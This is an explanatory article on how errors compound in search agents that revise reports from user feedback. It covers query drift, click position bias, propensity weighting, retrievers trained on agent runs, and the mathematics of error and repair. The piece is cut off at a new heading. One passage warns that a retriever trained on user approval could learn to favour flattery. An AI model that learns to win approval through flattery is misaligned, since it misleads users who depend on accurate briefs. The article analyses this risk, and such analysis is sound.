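# How errors build up in AI agents that act repeatedly on user feedback, and how such agents are evaluated and overseen

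## How a search agent works and where user feedback enters

A search agent is a program built around a large language model that looks for sources, ranks them, reads some of them and writes an answer from what it has read. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the model chooses an action, such as a search, receives the result and chooses again, often dozens of times before the user sees anything. Researchers and companies call a search agent that produces long reports with citations a deep research agent. OpenAI and Google both offer one.

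Users often correct the first answer or ask for more, and the agent repeats its process using their feedback. This suits work that nobody can specify fully in advance. But the agent builds each new version on its earlier work, so one mistake can affect several versions.

### One request, from question to revised answer

Suppose an official in an English city outside London asks for a two-page cited brief on whether low-traffic zones reduce road injuries. (The official and the agent's mistakes are invented; the studies are real.)

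The agent first splits the request into a plan of smaller questions: did injuries fall on the streets inside the zones, what happened on the roads around them, and does any evidence come from outside London? It also has to work out that British researchers use the term "low traffic neighbourhoods" for residential streets that through traffic cannot use. In ChatGPT, the user chooses the sources, can change the proposed plan before the research begins and can interrupt later to refocus it, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced the editable plan and the mid-run steering in February.

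The agent then sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), each result consists of a title, an address and a short snippet, and the agent can only search, open a page or stop. *AgentIR* (2026) describes the whole run as a chain in which the model repeatedly reasons, acts and observes until it gives a final answer. A step is one action and its observed result.

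Many systems put a re-ranker between the search engine and the agent. This second model compares each candidate text with the query and reorders the list. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, cut into passages of at most 250 words. Each search showed the agent five passages. With a classic word-matching retriever alone, the agent answered 57.2% of the questions correctly. When a re-ranker first reordered the top 50 passages, the agent answered 68.9% correctly and needed fewer searches (27.6 per question, down from 31.0). The agent was the same in both cases, and the re-ranker changed only which five of the fifty passages it saw. The agent doesn't see a passage ranked sixth unless another query brings it into the top five.

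A search agent takes notes on the pages it reads, then writes the brief from those notes. Larger systems divide this work between several model instances. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), readers extract information from documents, an aggregator merges their extracts into a "mini-report" for each task, and an orchestrator either issues new tasks or calls in a writer. Every piece of evidence carries an identifier that links it to its source, but a claim can still change on its way to the brief. A qualifier such as "inside the zones" can be dropped at any hand-off, and a user who later complains about the result will usually not know at which hand-off this happened.

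The first pass ends when the agent delivers the brief. The official reads it and replies, and the agent produces a new version. This cycle of output, response and new output is called a round, and it may contain dozens of steps.

Designs differ in what they carry into a new round. In the set-up of *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), the agent receives the original request with every earlier draft and every earlier comment. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) passes on less:

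r_t = A(q, r_{t−1}, f_{t−1})

Here A is the agent, q the request, r_{t−1} the previous report and f_{t−1} the feedback on it. The difference starts to matter by the third or fourth round. Under the shorter scheme, a correction from round one survives only if the latest draft still reflects it. The agent in that study also repeats the whole cycle each round and rewrites the report from scratch, which can also damage paragraphs that nobody criticised.

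### Four rounds with the official

*Low Traffic Neighbourhoods in London reduce road traffic injuries* (Furlong, Fevyer and colleagues, 2025) is the best source the agent finds. It compares police-recorded injuries before and after 113 London schemes were introduced. Injuries inside the neighbourhoods fell by 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%), but there was no evidence of a change on the boundary roads (−2%, with an interval from −5% to +2%). The first brief contains the sentence "Low-traffic zones cut road injuries by 35%." The number and citation are right, but the sentence omits that the figure applies only inside the zones.

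In round one, the official asks about the main roads around the zones. The agent adds a correct sentence about boundary roads but does not change the headline. In round two, the official asks for evidence from outside London. The agent adds two schemes in Oxford where casualties fell, taken from *Low Traffic Neighbourhoods cut pollution, reduce road traffic casualties* (2026), an article on the cycling news site road.cc.

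In round three, the missing words lead to a large error. The official asks how many injuries the city would avoid each year. Suppose the city records 1,000 injuries a year, 80 of them on streets inside the planned zones. The agent takes 35% of 1,000 and writes 350. The study supports at most 35% of 80, which is 28, and that assumes London's result carries over. Furlong and colleagues found a smaller benefit in the Outer London schemes introduced since 2020, which may resemble this city more closely. In round four the official, who has now opened the paper, points out that the 35% applies only inside the zones.

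The headline sentence is an error, meaning a wrong state in the agent's work. A failure is an outcome that does not meet the task's requirements, such as a committee voting based on the figure of 350 avoided injuries. The agent has a chance to prevent the failure in round four if it recalculates the estimate as well as correcting the sentence.

Other errors in the same run can end differently. Early on, the agent might open *Assessing the Polarising Impacts of Low-Traffic Neighbourhoods*, a Birmingham paper that also discusses low-emission zones, and confuse the two kinds of zone in its notes on air pollution. The brief is about injuries, so the confusion wastes a step but has no other effect. Or the agent might read Laverty, Aldred and Goodman's *The impact of introducing low traffic neighbourhoods on road traffic injuries* and mistake their three-fold decline for a London-wide result, when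 it comes only from the borough of Waltham Forest. A few steps later, it opens the study of 113 schemes and corrects its notes. When an agent repairs its own error during the run without outside help, this is called self-recovery. The 35% sentence had a third outcome, because later work built on it.

Error counts are therefore a poor guide to failure unless one also knows the kind of error. Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight search model, on several sets of questions and labeled its mistakes with help from GPT-5. They first counted mechanical faults, such as choosing the wrong tool or hitting a blocked page. On XBench-DS, 37% of steps contained such a fault, and the agent still answered 73% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of steps did, and it answered 17% correctly. The agent evidently recovered from many of these faults, but the comparison doesn't show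 that faults help, because BrowseComp's questions are far harder.

Mistakes of judgement, such as ignoring useful evidence or stopping too early, were much more closely associated with wrong answers. Yu and colleagues found no such mistakes in 17% of MiroThinker's runs on BrowseComp and 72% of its runs on XBench-DS, almost the same as its shares of correct answers. The two figures were further apart for GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS, where 19% of runs had no such mistakes but 41% of answers were correct.

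### What feedback changes, and for how long

The official's four messages are explicit feedback because they state what is wrong or missing. Implicit feedback is inferred from behaviour, such as the official spending ten minutes on the London study and closing the Oxford article at once. Some researchers use the term differently. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call follow-up messages "implicit" when users write them in the normal course of a conversation, without being asked for a rating. But a message that names a fault is explicit feedback, because the user says what is wrong.

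Feedback can act on three time scales, and different parts of the system change on each.

*Within a session*, feedback changes only the text the model reads. The official's correction is added to the request and the draft, and the model reads all of it before it acts again. The model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the search index and the re-ranker stay the same. If the official closes the session and starts a new one, the correction does not carry over.

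*Across sessions*, a system with stored memory saves notes and adds them to the model's input later. After round two, it might save "wants evidence from outside London". This changes the stored notes but not the model's weights, and it normally affects only this official's later work. If the system saves a false note, such as "low-traffic zones cut injuries by 35%", next month's brief on cycling begins with that mistake.

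*Across users*, developers collect feedback from many conversations and retrain the model or the ranker on it. This changes the weights, and so changes the answers everyone gets, including people who never gave feedback. Correcting a bad lesson then takes more than deleting a note. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*, describe reinforcement learning, the form of this training that best suits search agents. A reward signal, based on human judgements or factual correctness, shapes how the agent searches over many steps.

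User feedback is poor data for retraining. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reviews work on chat logs and describes thumbs up or down and short replies as noisy, sparse and skewed towards plain acceptance or rejection. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. When they tried using GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback automatically, it found only 36% of the feedback messages in full conversations.

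Praise was also an unreliable signal, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. When Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to produce better answers for training, results improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. These were older chat models without search tools. A further complication with a deep research agent is that the user judges the product of dozens of steps at once.

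### What 14 million search requests look like

The official sees none of those steps. The largest public record of them is in *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, between June and December 2025. The logs document steps through queries, times and search settings. They do not include the users' reactions, the agents' instructions or any sign of whether the final answer was right, so they provide no information about rounds.

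Ning and colleagues grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions by topic, starting a new session after any gap of more than ten minutes. Of these sessions, 48% had a single query. Of the rest, 90% had ten queries or fewer, and 89% of the gaps between queries lasted less than a minute. Hard benchmark questions produce far longer runs. gpt-oss-20b made about 30 searches per question in experiments by Meng and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 averaged 74 and hit the limit of 100 iterations on 354 of the 830 questions.

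It is unclear how typical this traffic is. All of it came from 558 internet addresses, an average of roughly 26,000 requests each, and 89% of the labelled multi-query sessions sought simple facts, such as who owns the snack brand Handi-Snacks. This looks more like traffic from researchers' automated pipelines than from officials who need a brief, although less than 0.4% of a large sample resembled questions from four well-known benchmarks.

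Each new query in a session changes the previous one. Ning and colleagues had a language model sort these changes into four kinds. The examples in the table are invented to fit the official's request.

| Change | Example of the next query after "low traffic neighbourhood injuries" | Share of changes | Overlap with the documents from the previous search | New words already present in earlier results |
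|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | "low traffic neighbourhood cyclist injuries London" | 22% | 23% | 78% |
| Broadening | "road injuries" | 9% | 23% | 53% |
| Moving to a related aspect | "low traffic neighbourhood boundary road traffic" | 37% | 7% | 70% |
| Near-repetition | "injuries in low traffic neighbourhoods" | 32% | 78% | 21% |

In every type of session, broadening the query was the rarest change agents made, and nearly half the time they narrowed the query at the next step. Repetition was common and mostly returned the same documents. In fact-seeking sessions, it rose to 43% of changes by the ninth step. Ning and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of a stalled search, but note that an agent double-checking its evidence would leave the same trace. These habits make an agent that starts with a wrong restriction in its query less likely to drop it on its own, though the logs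 lack the success labels needed to test this.

The last column of the table comes from a measure that Ning and colleagues call the context-driven term adoption rate. This is the fraction of words in a new query, excluding those in the previous query, that appear anywhere in the text the search service had returned so far. The average was 54%. It was 49% when only the results of the latest search were counted, so most of the overlapping words appear in text the agent had just retrieved.

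The 54% figure is rough. The measure ignores paraphrases, which lowers the figure, but long pages contain many ordinary words that match by chance, which raises it. Queries that add no new words are scored as zero, which partly explains the low figure for repetition. Ning and colleagues also had to reconstruct the evidence by rerunning the old queries, and they cannot tell what an agent read or used. The pattern is what one would expect if agents pick up vocabulary from the pages they retrieve, and a misleading term can enter the next query the same way as a useful one.

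## How feedback changes what is retrieved and ranked

Search engineers rewrote queries with words from retrieved documents decades before language models did. In this technique, called relevance feedback, the user marks some results as relevant or irrelevant, and the system builds a new query from those marks. Salton and Buckley begin *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* by observing that most users have little insight into how to word a query. In the official's case, a paper marked as relevant would supply the missing phrase "low traffic neighbourhoods".

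### Relevance feedback and query drift

The best-known version is Rocchio's update, which the SMART retrieval system made popular around 1970. It treats the query and every document as a list of numbers, one per term, and computes

new query = a × old query + b × mean of relevant documents − c × mean of non-relevant documents

The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. Reasonable values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15. The weight on negative feedback, c, is small because positive feedback has proved much more valuable. If the subtraction makes a term's weight negative, the system sets that weight to zero.

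Suppose there are only two terms, "zone" and "injury", and each number is a count. The official searches for "zone", which is (1, 0). The official then marks two injury studies, (2, 4) and (2, 2), as relevant and an article on low-emission zones, (4, 0), as irrelevant. The mean of the relevant documents is (2, 3), so the new query is

(1, 0) + 0.75 × (2, 3) − 0.15 × (4, 0) = (1.9, 2.25)

To score a document, the system multiplies its counts by the query's numbers and adds the results.

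| Document | Counts (zone, injury) | Score with old query | Score with new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First injury study | (2, 4) | 2 | 12.8 |
| Second injury study | (2, 2) | 2 | 8.3 |
| Low-emission article | (4, 0) | 4 | 7.6 |
| Report the official has not seen | (1, 4) | 1 | 10.9 |

The low-emission article falls from first place to last, and the unseen report rises from last to second. The official never typed "injury".

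Marking documents takes effort, so many systems skip it. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the system assumes that the top few results are relevant and applies the same update. In the example, the top result for "zone" was the low-emission article. Suppose it also contains "emission" six times. If the system treats only that article as relevant, the new query has a weight of 4 on "zone", 4.5 on "emission" and nothing on "injury". The next search will favour other pages about emissions, and if the system repeats the update, those pages will shape the following query.

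*Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), a section of an online textbook, illustrates query drift with a query about copper mines whose top results all concern mines in Chile, so that the query drifts towards Chile. It also reports that the technique mostly works and has improved results in TREC, a long-running series of retrieval tests. Despite such average gains, *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion* reports that automatic expansion does worse than the original query for many information needs. Its remedy is to run both queries and merge their results. The merged results were better than those of the original query alone and more robust than those of the expanded one.

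A search agent that takes its next search terms from the pages it has just read runs a similar risk. Unlike blind feedback, it can read a page and decide that the page is off topic. But if it misjudges the page, nothing in the loop returns it to the topic unless it still has the original question in its context.

### Why raw clicks favour the source already on top

Clicks take no extra effort from users, so search companies have long used them to train their rankers. In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked people's eyes as they searched the web and compared their clicks with manual judgements of relevance. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Users look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so a source ranked near the top gets more clicks whatever its quality, an effect called position bias.

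The eye-tracking study found that comparisons between results were more reliable. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the user probably prefers the third. But *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that such comparisons can only contradict the order on the screen, so a ranker trained on them tends to reverse the list.

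Using raw clicks has the opposite effect. Suppose sources A and B are equally good, and each is clicked by 40% of the users who look at it. A happens to start in first place, where every user looks at it, and B starts in second, where half of them do. In each round, 1,000 users search, and the system then ranks the sources by total clicks.

| Round | Total clicks on A | Total clicks on B | Gap | Corrected total for A | Corrected total for B |
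|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A's lead grows by 200 clicks a round although no user prefers A to B. If other sources push B down to fourth place, where perhaps a quarter of users look, B gets only 100 clicks a round and falls behind faster. The loop can also keep a worse source on top. If 60% of the users who look at B click on it, B still gets only 300 clicks in second place, against A's 400.

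### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

The last two columns of the table show the clicks after dividing each one by its propensity, the probability that the user examined the result. This method is called inverse propensity weighting. A click on A counts once and a click on B counts twice, so in the case where B is better, its 300 clicks become 600 and it overtakes A.

Joachims and colleagues use the same weights to judge a new ranking from clicks on an old one. Their measure is the sum of the positions at which the relevant results stand, so lower is better:

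estimated loss = sum over clicked results of (position in the new ranking ÷ probability that the user examined the result in the old ranking)

The proof assumes for now that users click every relevant result they examine and nothing else. If a user examines a relevant result with probability p, that result enters the sum with probability p and weight 1/p. On average it contributes p × 1/p = 1 times its position, the same as if users examined everything. The formula doesn't require judging whether unclicked results are relevant, which is useful because a missing click may only mean that the user never looked.

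Joachims and colleagues tested this with simulated clicks on a Yahoo collection whose documents human judges had rated for relevance. About a third of the clicks fell on irrelevant results. A ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved as the number of clicks grew, because additional clicks repeated the same bias. The ranker trained on weighted clicks kept improving and approached the quality of one trained on all the human ratings.

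Weighting clicks to correct for position increases variance. Suppose 100 users see a source in tenth place, only 10% of them examine it, and 40% of those click. The source gets four clicks on average, and each counts as ten, for a corrected total of 40, but chance typically moves that total by about 20. If the same source were in first place and all 100 users examined it, the expected total would also be 40, but the typical error would be only about 5. In the Yahoo tests, raw clicks worked better than weighted clicks when data was scarce. Capping the largest weights helped but let some bias back in.

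The correction also depends on good estimates of how likely users are to look at each position. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating a small probability did little harm, but underestimating it could make the ranking worse, since the resulting weights are too large. The simple model also assumes that position affects only whether users look at a result. If users also trust a result more because it is first, dividing by the probability that they look at it does not remove that advantage.

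### Changing the order on purpose

Developers can correct the bias in old clicks or change what users see, and *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) compares the two approaches. In practice, correcting the bias also requires some intervention to measure how likely users are to look at each result position. On a live search engine for scientific articles, Joachims and colleagues spent seven days swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The drop in clicks on the displaced result showed how much less often users looked at lower positions.

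They then trained a corrected ranker on 21 days of ordinary clicks and compared it with two other rankers. For each comparison, they merged the two rankings into one list and recorded which ranking's results got more clicks. Against the engine's hand-built ranking, the corrected ranker won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranker trained on raw clicks, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102. This is good evidence that the correction works on real data, although it comes from one specialised engine and a few hundred queries.

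Yue and Joachims (2009) had already built a learning method around such contests between rankings, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In a bandit problem, a learner has to choose among options while finding out how good they are. In the dueling version, it learns only which of two options did better. The search system makes a slightly altered copy of its ranking rule, merges the two rankings for the next user and counts the clicks on each one's results. If the altered copy's results get more clicks, the system moves its rule a small step towards the altered version and tries another alteration. Both rankings get an equal chance at the top places, so position bias favours neither.

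Exploration would remove the gap in clicks between A and B even if nobody knew the examination probabilities. If the system shows B first to half of the 1,000 users, each source collects 300 clicks. The swap doesn't reduce total clicks because the sources are equally good. If only 10% of the users who look at B found it worth a click, the two sources would get 450 clicks in total with A always first, but 375 with B first for half of the users. Learning which source is better would then mean 75 fewer useful visits.

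Only exploration can fix the ranking of a source that nobody sees. The correction would divide by the source's probability of being seen, which is zero, and clicks on other sources provide no information about it. This matters for search agents, which often receive only the top five or ten passages.

### What a thumbs-down on an answer leaves out

A click in a list of links at least points to one document, but a user who gets a generated answer usually reacts only to the final text. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *NExT-Search* that this breaks the feedback loop that improved web search for decades. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the system split the question badly, retrieved the wrong documents or wrote a poor answer from good ones.

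For the official's brief, for example, the agent found the right study but left out the words "inside the zones". If the official gives the brief a thumbs-down and developers use that rating to train the retriever, they will teach it to rank the best available source lower.

*NExT-Search* proposes two ways to collect feedback on each stage. One is the *user debug mode*, in which the user can open and edit the process. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with the request "Plan a trip to attend SIGIR 2025", an information retrieval conference in Padua. The user deletes a sub-question about sightseeing, adds one about registration fees and moves the one about conference dates ahead of the one about flights. The user can then reject an outdated document, restrict the search to the organisers' website and correct the date in the answer. ChatGPT's editable research plan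 already allows something like the sub-question edits.

Few users will do this much work. The *shadow user mode* therefore simulates each user with a language model, using a profile drawn from their past behaviour. When an answer disappoints the user, this stand-in suggests edits at each stage, and the user only confirms them. Dai and colleagues expect users to leave more of this work to the stand-in as it improves. This brings back the weakness of pseudo-relevance feedback, because the system would treat its own guess about what the user wants as feedback from the user. Asking users to confirm the edits limits this risk only while they still check the suggestions.

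*Online adaptation* uses the collected edits within the session. After each edit, the system repeats every stage after the edited one, so a new sub-question leads to new searches and a new answer. If the user corrects the answer itself, the system rewrites only the affected passages. *Offline update* uses the edits for retraining. The system would store the original version of each edited sub-question as a bad example and the user's version as a good one, and do the same with documents and passages of the answer. Developers would retrain each stage on its own examples, perhaps daily, starting from the previous day's model.

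User corrections can also be wrong. In the SIGIR illustration, the corrected answer gives the conference dates as 13–17 July, but the paper's publication details give 13–18 July. Offline update would add such an answer to the training data as a good example.

*NExT-Search* is a perspective paper. Dai and colleagues did not build the system or test it with users, and they left that work to others, citing a lack of public data. Their diagnosis is convincing without an experiment, because one rating cannot identify which of three stages failed. It is still unknown whether enough people would edit the stages, or whether a simulated user would imitate them well.

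### Training retrieval on what agents do

Unlike users of generated answers, agents leave a detailed record of each run, including each query, the results it returned and the documents the agent opened. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such records to train a retriever for search agents.

In 26,482 existing runs, agents reworded their queries, but the search tool kept returning the same documents. From the eighth search onward, an average of only 3.9 of the top ten results were new. More than half of the documents an agent had already opened came back in a later search, and 44% of those reappearances were in first place. These documents were still relevant to the query, but the agent had already used them.

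ITER therefore ranks documents by what they would add. Its input combines the user's main question, the agent's reasoning before the search, the current query and all earlier queries. Keeping the main question in the input guards against drift, as merging the original and expanded queries did.

For training data, Chen and colleagues ran Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, an open-weight search agent, on 10,000 questions with four different retrievers. They kept the 20,893 runs out of 40,000 that ended in the correct answer. The search tool filled each result list with documents it had not returned before, so the agent met a wider range of sources. From each search they then built training examples as follows:

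- A document that the agent opened before its next search counts as a good result if a second language model, after reading the agent's subsequent reasoning, judges that the document helped.
- A helpful document that the agent had opened before the current search counts as a bad result now, with a weight of 3, because its information is already used.
- A document that the agent had opened earlier and found unhelpful counts as a bad result with a weight of 1.
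- A document that appeared in the current results and that the agent never opened during the run counts as a bad result with a weight of only 0.3.

The table shows the share of questions that the same Tongyi agent answered correctly with different retrievers. InfoSeek-Eval contains 300 new questions of the kind used in training. BrowseComp-Plus is the harder set of 830 questions that Meng and colleagues used to test re-ranking. ITER was not trained on it. LRAT is an earlier retriever that also learned from agents' runs but receives only the current query.

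| Retriever | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching, no training) | 77.3% | 31.1% |
| Same base model as ITER, before training on runs | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| LRAT | 72.0% | 43.7% |
| ITER, current query only | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| ITER, full input | 78.7% | 49.2% |

ITER also beat LRAT with each of five other agents on both sets of questions, so training on Tongyi's behaviour also helped agents that behave differently. Removing the penalty on documents the agent had already used lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 43.5% on BrowseComp-Plus but made almost no difference on InfoSeek-Eval. On InfoSeek-Eval, the full system answered only about four more questions out of 300 correctly than plain word matching did. The evidence for training on agents' behaviour therefore comes mainly from BrowseComp-Plus, the harder set.

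### Is an agent's behaviour a sound sign of relevance?

The agent chooses which documents to open from a title and a snippet, so opening one is weak evidence that it is useful. Chen and colleagues recognise this and add the second model as a check, but that model reads the agent's account of what it learned. If the agent misreads a paper on low-emission zones and writes that the paper settles the question about injuries, the second model may well approve the document.

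Ignoring a document is even weaker evidence against it. In 26.7% of the good examples, the agent opened a document it had passed over in the results of an earlier search. Chen and colleagues therefore gave unopened documents little weight. When they weighted all three kinds of bad example equally, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 45.3%, though that change also weakened the penalty on documents already used.

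The strongest safeguard was the filter on correct answers, and it would be hard to keep in daily use. Chen and colleagues suggest that ITER could in principle learn continually from newly completed runs, but there is no answer key for a task like the official's brief. Almost half of the original 40,000 runs failed the filter, so without it the retriever would also learn from mistaken runs. A user's approval could replace the answer key, but the retriever would then learn to favor whatever leads users to approve, including flattery.

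Continual learning would also recreate the exposure loop. An agent can open only documents the retriever returns, and its choices would then train the next retriever. Using four retrievers and removing repeated results gave agents a wider choice of documents in ITER's training data, much as deliberate exploration widens the range of results users can click. But ITER's training weights do not correct for a document's position in the list. If agents favour the top result as people do, the training data will reflect that preference.

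Another way to reduce dependence on the ranking is to give the agent more documents to choose from. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026) let the agent use text commands to search a folder of up to 1,000 documents for each query. On 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5.4-mini answered 78% correctly with this design and 68% with a conventional list of five results per search. Having more documents to choose from probably explains little of the difference, because the two designs retrieved almost the same share of the key documents. The conventional agent gave no answer to 12 questions, compared with one for the new design.

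A more direct test of a retrieved item's usefulness is whether it changes the result. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), which concerns agents that retrieve records of other agents' past runs, labels items by comparing an agent's performance with a piece of a past run in its input against the same agent's performance with no retrieval. A document that the agent opened and praised gets no credit if it did not help. The method needs extra runs to produce its labels. It also needs a reliable way to score each result, which an open-ended brief doesn't provide.

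## The mathematics of compounding error

A run can contain dozens of steps, so even a small chance of error at each step could ruin many runs. The number ruined depends on whether one error makes the next more likely and whether the agent repairs its errors.

### The simplest calculation

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the run succeeds only if all n steps are right. The chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms:

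n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 30 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks an agent can complete half the time about ten times as long, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

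The formula needs four assumptions:

- The chance of an error is the same at every step.
- Errors are independent, so a mistake at step 3 does not change the chance of a mistake at step 4.
- The agent never repairs an error.
- Every step matters, so a single error makes the run fail.

The last three assumptions did not hold for the official's brief. The missing words "inside the zones" led to a second error, in the estimate of avoided injuries. The agent corrected its misreading of the Waltham Forest study, and its confusion about low-emission zones did no harm.

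The first assumption is doubtful too. Critics of language models often apply the formula to tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. With a 1% error rate, only 37% of 100-token texts would be correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely settle the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of success becomes

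(1 − error rate on key tokens)^k × (1 − error rate on other tokens)^(n − k)

If every token in a 1,000-token text has a 1% error rate, the text will be fully correct about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 50 tokens carry that 1% risk and the others have an error rate of 0.001%, the chance of a fully correct text is about 60%. This chance still decays exponentially, but mainly with the number of difficult decisions rather than the length of the text.

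### One mistake can lead to unfamiliar states

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying a teacher's recorded actions, describes precisely what happens when errors are not independent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested the method on a racing game in which a person steered a car and the program learned to steer from the image on the screen. A good driver rarely goes near the edge of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from there. If a small mistake takes the program's car to the edge, the program has had little training for that situation and is more likely to make another mistake.

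Suppose the learner errs at rate e in the situations its teacher encounters, and a run lasts T steps. In a bad case, the learner never gets back after its first mistake, and every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. Each has a probability of roughly e, so the expected cost is about

e × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = e × T(T + 1) ÷ 2

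The average number of steps lost grows with the square of T, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples it. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, independent mistakes would lose 0.1 steps on average, but this learner loses about 5. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra loss is at most T²e, which is 10 steps in this example. Some problems produce quadratic growth, so no better general guarantee is possible for this kind of training.

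Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the system records every situation it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to.
3. The teacher states what action it would have taken in each of these situations.
4. The system adds the answers to all the earlier examples, retrains the learner and goes back to step 2.

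The learner therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. After enough repetitions, its extra loss is at most about u × T × e, plus a constant. Here e is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss is of order Te. If one wrong action can spoil the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the extra loss can again grow quadratically with T.

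The official's comments resemble the teacher's answers in step 3 because they concern a draft the agent itself produced. But DAgger's teacher gives an answer for every situation in the run, whereas the official sees only the draft. And the official's comments would improve later runs only if developers retrained the model on them.

Plain imitation can sometimes do as well as DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the teacher's action. The paper bounded the learner's departures from the teacher over whole runs instead of single steps. In the simplest case, the chance of any departure during a run shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of the run's length, T. A departure can lose at most the full reward for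 the run. If that reward has a fixed maximum, the expected reward lost does not depend on T. If every step can earn a point, the expected reward lost grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger in a forgiving task.

The result requires a teacher who always acts the same way in the same situation and a learner that can copy that behaviour exactly. The learner must also use the same rules at every step, or the quadratic penalty can remain. The penalty can also remain if the teacher acts partly at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The people whose writing trains language models do not always write the same thing in the same situation, so the strongest guarantee does not carry over directly. In small experiments on text generation, Foster and colleagues found that performance was largely independent of length, but they describe these results as more nuanced than those from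 their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game.

### What repair changes

A simple model of repair has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off with probability e, and an agent that is off track returns with probability r. The shares settle when as many runs leave the track as return to it, that is, when e × (share on track) = r × (share off track). This gives

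long-run share of time off track = e ÷ (e + r)

If an agent has a 2% chance of going off track at each step (e = 0.02) and, once off track, a 30% chance of recovering at each step (r = 0.3), then in the long run it is on track 0.3 ÷ 0.32, or about 94%, of the time. It gets close to this level within about ten steps. Without repair, the chance of still being on track after 50 steps is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

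Only 36% of 50-step runs contain no error, whether or not the agent can repair its errors. Repair does raise the chance that the agent is on track at step 50, which is what matters for a brief that the user sees only when it is finished. Repair helps much less when the agent sends an email at every step, because recipients see the errors before the agent can repair them.

The chain also connects the two results from imitation learning. An error lasts 1/r steps on average, or about 3.3 steps when r = 0.3, and this duration corresponds to u. Over 50 steps, the agent spends about 3 steps off track with repair and 19 without it. The number of steps off track grows in proportion to the length of the run when r is well above zero, but when r is zero it at first grows with the square of the length.

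The decay returns when some errors are irreversible. Suppose that, besides the repairable errors, each step has a 0.2% chance of an error that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

| Steps | On track without repair | On track with repair | On track with repair and a 0.2% chance of an irreversible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 94% | 85% |
| 100 | 13% | 94% | 77% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 94% | 34% |

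The last column is the second multiplied by 0.998^n. Over 50 steps, the rare irreversible errors lower the success rate by 9 percentage points. Over 500 steps, they account for most of the failures. To make an agent reliable over long runs, developers therefore have to reduce irreversible errors in particular, even if repairable ones are ten times as common.

An error that the agent never notices has the same effect, although someone else could still undo it. The model also gives old and new errors the same chance of repair, which is probably too optimistic. The official's agent only had to restore three missing words in the first draft, but by round three it also had to recalculate the estimate of avoided injuries. The repair rate of 0.3 is only an illustration, since self-recovery varies with the agent, the task and the kind of error. The same chain can describe a draft over several rounds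 if r includes the user's corrections.

### Do models make more errors after seeing their own?

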